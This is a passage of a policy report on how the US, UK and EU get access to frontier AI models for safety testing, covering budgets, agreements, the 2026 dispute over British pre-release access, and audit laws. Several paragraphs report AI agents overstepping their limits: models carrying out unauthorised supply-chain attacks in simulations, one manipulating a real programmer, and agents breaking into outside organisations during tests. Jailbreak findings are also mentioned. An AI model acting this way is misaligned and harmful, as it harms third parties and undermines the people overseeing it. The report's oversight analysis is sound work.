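Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or suppress a finding to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, said such important decisions should be explained in public. He also objected that treating model safety as a security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Supporters of the change say being closer to Trump might bring CAISSI more attention and money.

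The supporters have a point, because CAISI's distance from the White House did not help it in the dispute over Mythos. Close links with political leaders do not have to corrupt the testing. The British institute has such links, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than CAISI has.

CAISI has few protections against pressure to alter its findings. It has no founding law or permanent director and publishes no reports, and its informal reporting line leaves fewer records of who asked for what. The Associated Press gave no example of an altered finding, but people outside the government would be unlikely to hear of one.

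### Is a secret test still an audit?

An examination can count as an audit even if nobody publishes the result. American bank supervisors also keep their ratings secret, but they can order a bank to change. CAISI cannot give AI companies such orders, so its secret findings lead to action only if the company chooses to act or a more powerful official takes notice.

Secret testing works best for problems the developer would want to fix anyway. If CAISI finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer will usually want to fix the flaw, and secrecy gives it time to do so. The developer has much less reason to act on a finding that its model should be delayed for three months.

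Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the tests. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking may miss a huge mistake the agent made on the way, so the tester needs to examine every step. Nobody outside the government can tell whether CAISSI does this. Customers, insurers and rival evaluators also can't learn from the results, because they never see them.

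CAISI does useful testing for developers and security agencies, but the public gets little of what it would expect from an audit. CAISI could correct much of this at little expense by publishing the name of each model it tested, the dates, the kind of access and the number of staff-days, and by stating whether the developer fixed the problems CAISI found. These details would not show anyone how to attack infrastructure such as a power grid. Listing an unreleased model might reveal that it exists, but CAISI could wait until its release to add it.

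## Britain from 2025 to October 2026: early access lost and regained

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, had more money than CAISI and could still publish its findings. But it had no legal right of access to the models it tested, and nearly all of them came from American companies. In September 2026 it emerged that Anthropic had withheld a new model from the institute, and the White House asked two developers to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. By mid-October Britain said it was testing the latest models again.

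### What £66 million a year bought

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said it would concentrate on the most serious risks rather than bias or freedom of speech, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, moved the institute into the department that serves him and the Cabinet.

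AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public research computing, though that figure is the value of a national programme, not part of the institute's budget. At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million, which fits Transformer's estimate that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding.

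Even this is small by industry standards. LawAI (2026) cites reports that Meta offered one researcher a package worth €190 million, more than the yearly budget of CAISI, the European AI Office or the British institute. The institute has nevertheless hired former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level "capture-the-flag" tasks, hacking puzzles in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete these before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The institute also tested it on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22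 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 60 per cent. But no earlier model had finished the simulation, so even one success would have been a first. A more important limit is that the simulation left out defences such as security staff responding to an attack in real time. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that the institute "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. The institute did conclude that the model could exploit weakly defended ones, and urged organisations to install updates and control who can log in.

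AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, AISI published an evaluation of whether it would go beyond its instructions. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that victims then install themselves) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The results came too late for anyone deciding whether to adopt Astra at launch.

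Developers can act on some findings before they become public. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, configurations it did not sell and internal security information. They looked for ways around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. By December 2025 the institute's testers needed several hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes with the previous generation of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and nobody has measured how much of the increase in time came from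 their work.

A developer that gives a tester a model with reduced safeguards has to trust the tester to prevent it from causing harm, as well as to keep the developer's secrets. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. Its investigators found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of these runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's Mythos 5, running without safety filters, tried to manipulate a real programmer. The institute disclosed the incident itself and later tightened its security.

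### What the memoranda promised

While the institute was testing these companies' models, other parts of the government wanted their products and investment. Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. The memoranda, like the American agreements of 2024, are not binding, and in many places the two sides agreed only to explore an idea.

| Developer and date | Work with the institute | Public services | Investment and research |
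|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Research on models' abilities and security risks | Explore uses of Claude in government services | Study AI's effects on the economy |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Share technical information on abilities and risks | Look for uses in areas such as justice, defence and education | Explore investment in British AI infrastructure and a larger London office |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Joint safety research, with shared models and data | Explore tools for schools | Open an automated laboratory and give British scientists priority access to research tools |

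The government offered to try the companies' products in its departments and to cooperate on building infrastructure. These offers give a developer a reason, unrelated to testing, to stay on good terms with Britain. They also give ministers a reason to avoid a quarrel with a company whose software they hope to use.

The memoranda do not guarantee the institute access to every new model or a minimum number of days with each one. Access before release depends on separate voluntary agreements with the developers. The government reveals little about how these agreements work in practice, so the public might never have known if a company had stopped cooperating. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all provided their latest models before release. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary"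 on testing, according to Parallel Parliament.

Critics suspect that Britain also held off legislating in exchange for access. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by October 2026 it had not introduced them. Ministers have openly defended the lack of binding rules. In April 2026 Narayan said the great majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that the institute's role was to build evidence (Parallel Parliament). When MPs asked in May how the government was ensuring responsible development, he named the institute first, according to Westminster Brief.

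The government therefore uses voluntary testing as part of its case for the present rules, but this does not show that ministers dropped a bill in exchange for access. The memoranda contain no promise to hold back a law, and no published letter or minute shows a developer asking for such a promise. Ministers had other reasons to wait, including good relations with an American administration that disliked such laws. The critics' explanation is plausible, but so far the only evidence for it is timing and motive.

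### How Britain lost and regained access

Britain had some warning that it could lose early access. On 12 June the US government imposed its export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Four days later a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief. In July the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

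On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given the model to the institute, though comparable American organisations had it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said this was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The government does not list the models it tests, so that claim is hard to check, and in 2024 MPs had complained of reports that developers were withholding models. Officials told the FT they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

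In the government's first response, on or before 9 September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The response did not address access to Mythos 5.1.

Parliament was struggling to question the institute. On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier. The institute had now offered a date when MPs would be away. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

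De Zoete confirmed the loss of access in a letter to the committee that month. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so it had not singled out the British institute. De Zoete added that the institute still tested some of the world's most capable models before release and had "trusted relationships" with their developers, Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

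On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies", and that the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

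A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the British government said publicly that the institute was still working closely with the United States and both companies. Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations proposing that the institute take a leading role in AI safety and regulation.

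How much access Britain lost is less certain than some headlines suggested. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. But Politico had reported a request to delay sharing, and its evidence that Anthropic was complying came from an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said whether the institute had received the models launched on 22 September. Anthropic also did not say publicly that the White House had told it to withhold Mythos 5.1, though its announcement makes some coordination likely.

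On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, by then minister for AI, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

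Narayan's statement is good evidence about Argon but weaker evidence that the old arrangement had fully returned. Argon is Google's model, and the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported that Google had already given Argon to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders and entered the US government's voluntary review process. The institute could therefore have been testing Argon after an American review, as the White House wanted. Narayan did not list the other models or say that Mythos 5.1 was among them. He was confident of access but said a country that relies on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express).

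The pressure came from a third party with more power over the developers. In the repeated game described earlier, cooperation collapsed once such pressure was possible. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon and had recently been under export restrictions, so it had much more to lose by upsetting the White House than by disappointing Britain. Neither the institute nor the developers had obviously become less willing to cooperate. The institute was still offering free expert testing and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model.

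The American case for going first is reasonable up to a point, because each additional tester is another place from which a model that finds software flaws might leak. But going second leaves Britain only the time that remains before launch. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch and the American review takes 30, Britain gets 10 days, or none if the developer brings the launch forward by 10 days. Testing side by side, as the two governments did in 2024, would give both more time.

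### Would a British law have helped?

The Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed a stronger arrangement on 13 July, before Mythos 5.1 was public, with a dedicated British regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene after finding harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument that the AI Security Institute has excellent technical staff but depends on companies' goodwill and has little connection to anyone who can act on its findings.

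The main objection is that a British law may not be enforceable against the developer of an unreleased model on a server in the United States. Parliament can write a law that applies to foreign companies, but a regulator needs something in Britain to enforce it against. Enforcement is fairly easy when a model is about to go on sale in Britain, because the regulator could forbid the launch until the institute had tested the model for, say, 20 working days. A developer that wanted British customers would then have a reason to provide the model early, though it could also launch elsewhere first and delay the British launch.

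Mythos 5.1 is a harder case because Anthropic was not offering it to anyone in Britain. With no British launch to forbid, the regulator would have had to threaten the company's other British business, such as sales of its ordinary Claude models. If American export controls prohibited the transfer, Anthropic would have had to break one country's law to obey the other's. It would probably have obeyed the United States, which can cut off all its foreign customers, and accepted the British penalty.

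According to the reports, though, the White House made a request in September, not an export ban. A legal duty is more useful against a request than against a ban. A company could tell the White House that British law required it to provide the model, and the two governments would have to settle the matter. Without such a duty, the company loses little by granting the American request, because its agreement with Britain is only voluntary. A British regulator would therefore have improved the institute's chances of getting Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol more than its chances of getting Mythos 5.1.

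Compulsion could also make developers less open. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that companies are reluctant to give the European AI Office access because it is a regulator. The British institute gets early versions and internal security information partly because companies expect help in return. A statute could not easily list everything a cooperative engineer might volunteer. Keeping the regulator separate from the institute would protect some of that openness. The institute could keep working with companies by agreement, and the regulator would step in if a company refused or failed to fix a serious problem the institute had found. But developers would know that anything they showed the institute might reach the regulator, so the law would have to specify which findings the institute must pass on.

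Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other. This would address the September interruption more directly than a British law, which could not bind the White House, the cause of the interruption. A useful guarantee would give British and American testers access to a model on the same day, under the same security rules.

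In return, British testers could take on work that CAISI lacks the money and staff to do, and share the results before either government publishes them. The two bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026 (AISI). An American president could still withdraw from the agreement but would lose Britain's help, whereas the White House gave up almost nothing with the request in September.

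## Legal rights of access in the European Union and US states, 2024 to 2028

The White House could interrupt British testing just by asking, because no law required OpenAI or Anthropic to supply a model. The European Union passed such a law in June 2024, the AI Act, which lets the European Commission examine general-purpose AI models and, since 2 August 2026, fine developers that refuse. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, but these mostly require developers to produce documents.

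### The Commission's powers, step by step

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must test it for large-scale dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The AI Office enforces these rules for the Commission. Its "first tool of choice" is a technical dialogue with the developer, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and its formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

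The mildest of these powers, under Article 91 of the Act, lets the Commission ask developers for the technical documents they must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must give its reasons and a deadline. The developer must answer, and it remains responsible for a misleading answer even if its lawyers wrote it. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

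The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can do this if the information it requested was insufficient to judge whether the developer had complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The second ground doesn't require an information request first, which would matter in an emergency. In either case, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

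Article 92 mentions access through APIs and access to source code. Source code is an odd example, because a language model's abilities are in its weights, and the code that runs it reveals little about what it can do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific and lets the Commission ask for the weights, for access to the servers that host the model, and for a way to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have.

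The regulation also bars developers from imposing technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, so a developer could not comply by providing an interface that returns only two responses a minute. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the examiners do. The regulation does not explicitly mention reduced-safeguard models, but it seems to cover them, since refusals impede a search for dangerous abilities and some employees normally have access to a version without refusals. No published British or American testing agreement places such extensive requirements on developers.

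The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, choosing them from a public call, a standing list or the scientific panel. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto one. This meets the most important condition from the Gujarat trial, that the company being examined cannot replace an examiner who embarrasses it.

The independence rules may cause the Commission more difficulty. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned by working for a developer or testing its models under contract. The Commission can still appoint such a person, but then it has to defend the choice.

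If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. To avoid such requests, a developer can offer commitments. The Commission may then make them binding and close the matter, which gives the developer certainty but prevents it from withdrawing the commitments.

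Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company can be fined for refusing access to a model even if the model turns out to be harmless. For a large developer, the maximum fine equals about 11 days of sales, which is a lot of money for withholding a document. Some companies might still accept it to keep a valuable model on schedule, though losing the European market would cost them far more.

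Fining a developer also takes time, because the Commission must first present preliminary findings, let the developer see the evidence and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel the fine. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission block a model from the market before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious harm and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

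In proceedings over a fine, the Commission decides what counts as a business secret. It can require a developer to justify each claim of secrecy, and may treat the information as open if the developer does not. A British or American tester that has given a developer the right to redact is in a weaker position than the Commission. However, the regulation does not require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation or to announce that one is under way.

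### What signing the code of practice gives a developer

The Act states its duties in general terms, so the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that describes one way of meeting them. Signing is optional, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a developer can demonstrate compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

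A signatory gets a fairly detailed description of what the AI Office will accept, so it doesn't have to invent its own method and persuade officials that the method is good enough. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine, but doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it. A signatory that mostly kept its commitments could expect a smaller fine, while one that openly broke them might look worse than a company that had never made any.

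In return, a signatory to the code should have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test any model with systemic risk before release. It can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed. It can also release the model without them if it looked early for evaluators and found none, but it should then allow for greater uncertainty about the risk. After release, the signatory should give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning.

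These are generous terms compared with the memoranda in Britain and the United States. But the developer arranges the testing and picks the evaluators, and the word "qualified" gives it wide discretion over whom to pick. The second exception is also a bit too convenient for developers, because few organisations can test a frontier model, and a company that searches diligently may well find none available.

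### Four or five meetings about Mythos

In the spring of 2026, the European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act. Anthropic had given selected companies and Britain's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was good at finding software flaws. The Commission wanted to know what the model could do to European systems. It had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

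OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its new security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being asked. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, praised OpenAI's transparency and contrasted it with Anthropic. He said the Commission had had "good exchanges" with Anthropic, but nothing that allowed him to speculate about access. The offer made OpenAI look more cooperative than its main rival, and OpenAI had chosen which model to offer and when.

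Regnier did not answer when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos. Anthropic may never have refused, since it may never have been formally asked. The Commission may also have avoided asking because it expected a refusal and had no way to insist. Anthropic's reasons are not public.

The contrast with Britain is easier to explain, because the British institute could offer skilled testers, a record of useful findings and a secure place to work. Regnier could not yet say which EU body would use GPT-5.5 Cyber, but named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's technology department as candidates. Asked how the Commission would protect a model that might be dangerous in the wrong hands, he promised only that it would take the necessary precautions. A developer worried about leaks would want more detail. It would also have reason to be wary of revealing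 its weaknesses to a regulator that would gain the power to fine it a few months later.

### Thirty-six officials

The AI Office had about 145 staff when its powers took effect, but only about 35 worked on the most powerful models, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on reporting by Politico, gives 37. AP reported that the office was expanding by "an additional 38 people". Because 38 is so close to the other figures, it may be the size of the existing unit and not an expansion that would double it.

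Unlike the British institute, the AI Office's unit has powers of compulsion. But it has only about a third as many people as the institute's technical staff of more than 100, and some of them are presumably lawyers and administrators.

Hiring has been slow, partly because EU salaries are lower than the industry's. The unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 to the end of 2025, so the director of the AI Office ran it as well. Matthieu Delescluse took over in January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecommunications policy, but had not worked directly on AI safety. Théophile Touzet, an AI researcher, gave the estimate of 35 staff to Dagens PS, which put the number needed at more than 150. Eight think tanks wrote an open letter asking for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

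If 12 of the 36 staff did nothing but evaluate models for 220 days a year, they would have 2,640 staff-days. An evaluation that takes ten people 20 working days to prepare and another 20 to carry out uses 400 staff-days, so the unit could manage six or seven a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together released at least five models in September 2026 alone. The office would have to choose which models to evaluate, and a developer could reasonably expect that any particular model would not be chosen.

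In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, covering several kinds of risk. That is roughly what Congress gives CAISI in a year. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Contractors can build and run tests, but officials still have to decide which model to examine, write a request that will hold up in court and judge the result.

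The Commission also needs a secure place to examine models. In September 2026 it was still setting up secure environments in which it could test the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, its right to ask for weights has little practical use, because few responsible officials would want an ordinary government server to hold a model that can attack power companies. Inspecting the model at the developer's premises would avoid moving the weights, but it would make the examiners depend on the company's machines and engineers.

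### The first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026. It sent one set of requests to developers of the most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model, and how they monitor a model once the public is using it. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. A second set, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

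The third question lets an office with too few testers find out by letter how well outside evaluators were allowed to test a model. If a developer gave an evaluator only one week and a public interface, the AI Office can treat a clean result with suspicion.

Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. In exchange for talking freely, a company avoids formal questions, which can lead to a fine if it answers them falsely. This saves both sides effort and is not improper as long as the informal answers are as complete as the formal ones would have been, but outsiders cannot check whether they are.

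Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The name has caused some confusion over whether a company has to reply. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company may ignore a "simple" request about certain finished AI systems, though it can still be fined for a misleading answer. General-purpose models come under Article 91, which makes an answer compulsory. Euractiv reported that, in practice, the Commission would follow an unanswered request with a second one before imposing a fine.

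During the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations, in each case during tests. Both developers told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as recounted in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Constantin noted that The Next Web had not verified this independently.

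This is the advantage a legal power is supposed to have over a voluntary arrangement, under which an American or British tester that found the documents inadequate could only have asked again.

The office does not seem to have gone beyond information requests. By 2 December there was no public sign of a fine or an evaluation under Article 92, and Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, was still drawing lessons from the requests. Four months is not long for a new regulator with a small staff, but it is quite long compared with the life of a frontier model. The models that misbehaved in July had successors by September.

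Enforcement may also strain relations with the United States. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the Trump administration might treat it as an attack on American commercial interests. The Commission has resisted such pressure before, fining Google €890 million under another law in July. But in September the administration intervened in a foreign government's access to American models, and it could do so again.

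### Does the right begin before release?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that an agent's escape from a test is part of testing, however bad the consequences.

The Commission can reasonably reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that a real company's computers meet that description. But the Act's drafters had planned trials in mind when they wrote that phrase, such as testing a medical system in a hospital, and nobody planned for these agents to leave the test. A court could rule either way. The Commission has a stronger case if the same model was already on sale, or if the question is whether the company's safety procedures, which it must have for its released models, were adequate.

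The dispute also affects ordinary access, because governments most want to examine a model before its release and the exemption could make the Commission wait until the model is on the market. The code of practice partly makes up for this by asking signatories to arrange outside tests before release. A developer that wants to sell in Europe also has a reason to show the AI Office a model early, since the office could restrict the model later.

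It is unclear whether these powers would have given EU regulators access to Mythos, even if they had been in force. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and Anthropic had given Mythos to a small group of partners. Whether such a preview counts as being on the market would depend on who received it and on what terms. The June export restrictions would also have created the same conflict of laws that a British regulator would face, though the EU's much larger market gives it more leverage.

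### California and New York ask for documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. In California, a developer that releases a new model must also publish a report on it, including how far outside evaluators took part in assessing its risks, but the developer doesn't have to use any.

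Neither law requires a developer to admit an auditor or let the state test a model. The law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own plan. Developers pay for writing the documents, and can leave out trade secrets and details that would create a security risk. In return, they get fairly light duties. A company that breaks the Californian law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the law's strictest duties.

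Employees may prove a better source than the documents. California protects staff who report dangers and lets them sue over retaliation. New York's law has no such provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

One of two other Californian bills that dealt directly with auditors was SB 813. As proposed in 2025, it would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models for safety. Certification was to be optional, but a certified developer would have had some protection if someone later sued it over an injury. This was the clearest exchange in any of these proposals, since developers would have accepted inspection in return for a better position in court. Its weakness was that a certificate from a lenient body would have given as much protection as one from a strict body, unless the state noticed the difference and withdrew the lenient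 body's approval.

AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct by them, but it would not have required any frontier developer to hire one. Neither bill had given California an audit requirement by July 2026, when DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law as the only one in the country that required audits.

### Illinois adds a yearly audit

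Illinois's SB 315 largely follows the other two laws but also requires an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days to comply.

The developer hires and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the fee cannot depend on the audit's result and that neither party can have any other financial interest in the other. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

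These rules would have stopped Arthur Andersen from selling consulting to Enron while auditing it. But each developer still chooses its own auditor and can choose another the next year, so an auditor that knows it will lose the client over a bad result has a reason to be lenient, even without a bonus for a good one. Polluting factories in Gujarat hired auditors known to be lenient, and these rules would not have prevented that.

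The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit. According to Wilson Sonsini, this includes unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. This is an improvement because someone outside the company can see what was removed. The auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

The auditor's right to test the model is less clear. The audit covers whether the developer complies with the law and follows its own safety plan, and the law firms mostly describe access to "materials". An auditor could argue that it needs to run the model to confirm that the developer's test results are genuine, and the developer could reply that its records are enough. An auditor that depends on the developer for next year's fee probably won't take the dispute to court.

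The safety plan is also a weak point. The developer writes the standard that the auditor will judge it by, so a company that makes vague promises can easily keep them. But an auditor can determine with some confidence whether a developer followed its own plan.

The developer must post a "high-level summary" for the public within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Someone investigating a disaster in 2031 could therefore find out what the auditor knew in 2028, and that possibility may do more to keep auditors honest than the public summary does.

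A developer that refuses an audit violates Illinois law, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty. Accepting an audit brings the developer little beyond compliance and perhaps a report to show its customers, and the state does not reward it for choosing a demanding auditor.

### The federal plan to license auditors

The Great American AI Act, a draft package by Obernolte and Trahan, would increase CAISI's budget and require every large frontier developer to hire a government-licensed private auditor, which the draft calls an independent verification organisation. Developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. According to Transformer, CAISI would license and supervise the auditors, and would move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department.

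If CAISI could withdraw an auditor's licence for missing an obvious problem, an auditor that was lenient to keep one client would risk its whole business. As in the regulatory-markets game, this threat deters leniency only if the government finds out about the violations that auditors miss. CAISI would therefore have to repeat some of the tests itself, with its own access to the models. On a budget like the roughly $15 million it had in 2026, it could not do much of this for five developers, let alone supervise a new profession. The draft's $100 million a year would make both more realistic.

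Depending on the final wording, the draft's override of state laws could abolish the Illinois audit before it has taken place. Replacing the audit with a well-funded federal scheme might be worthwhile. But if Congress passed the override and then did not fund the scheme, developers would be audited by federally licensed auditors whom hardly anyone was checking.

### Access to a model and access to documents

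| Law | Who examines | Who pays | What the examiner may see | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The EU | Documents and the model, including its weights | A fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, and possible loss of the market |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Not applicable | Published plans and reports | A civil penalty |
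| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Not applicable | Published plans and reports | A civil penalty |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | The developer | All "reasonably necessary" materials; access to the model is uncertain | A civil penalty |
| Federal draft | A licensed auditor the developer hires | The developer | Depends on the final bill | Not yet law |

Only the EU gives a public body a clear right to examine a model. Illinois gives a private auditor a right to documents, and California and New York give the public only what the developer writes for publication.

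The EU's right of access also needs the most public money, because officials or their contractors have to do the testing. Illinois avoids that expense by making the developer pay for the audit, which means the developer chooses the auditor. The state attorney general's office will still need a few people who can tell when an audit of a frontier model is poor.

The two systems may compete for the same experts. An evaluator who audits OpenAI for Illinois from 2028 will have had a contract with a developer, which the Commission counts against the evaluator's independence for at least a year. The Commission could keep a small group of evaluators who work only for public bodies, but it would have to pay them enough to turn down work from developers. The EU already charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for their supervision under the Digital Services Act. A similar fee on frontier developers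 could pay for these evaluators without letting any developer choose who examines it.

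## August to November 2026: outside evaluators placed inside the companies

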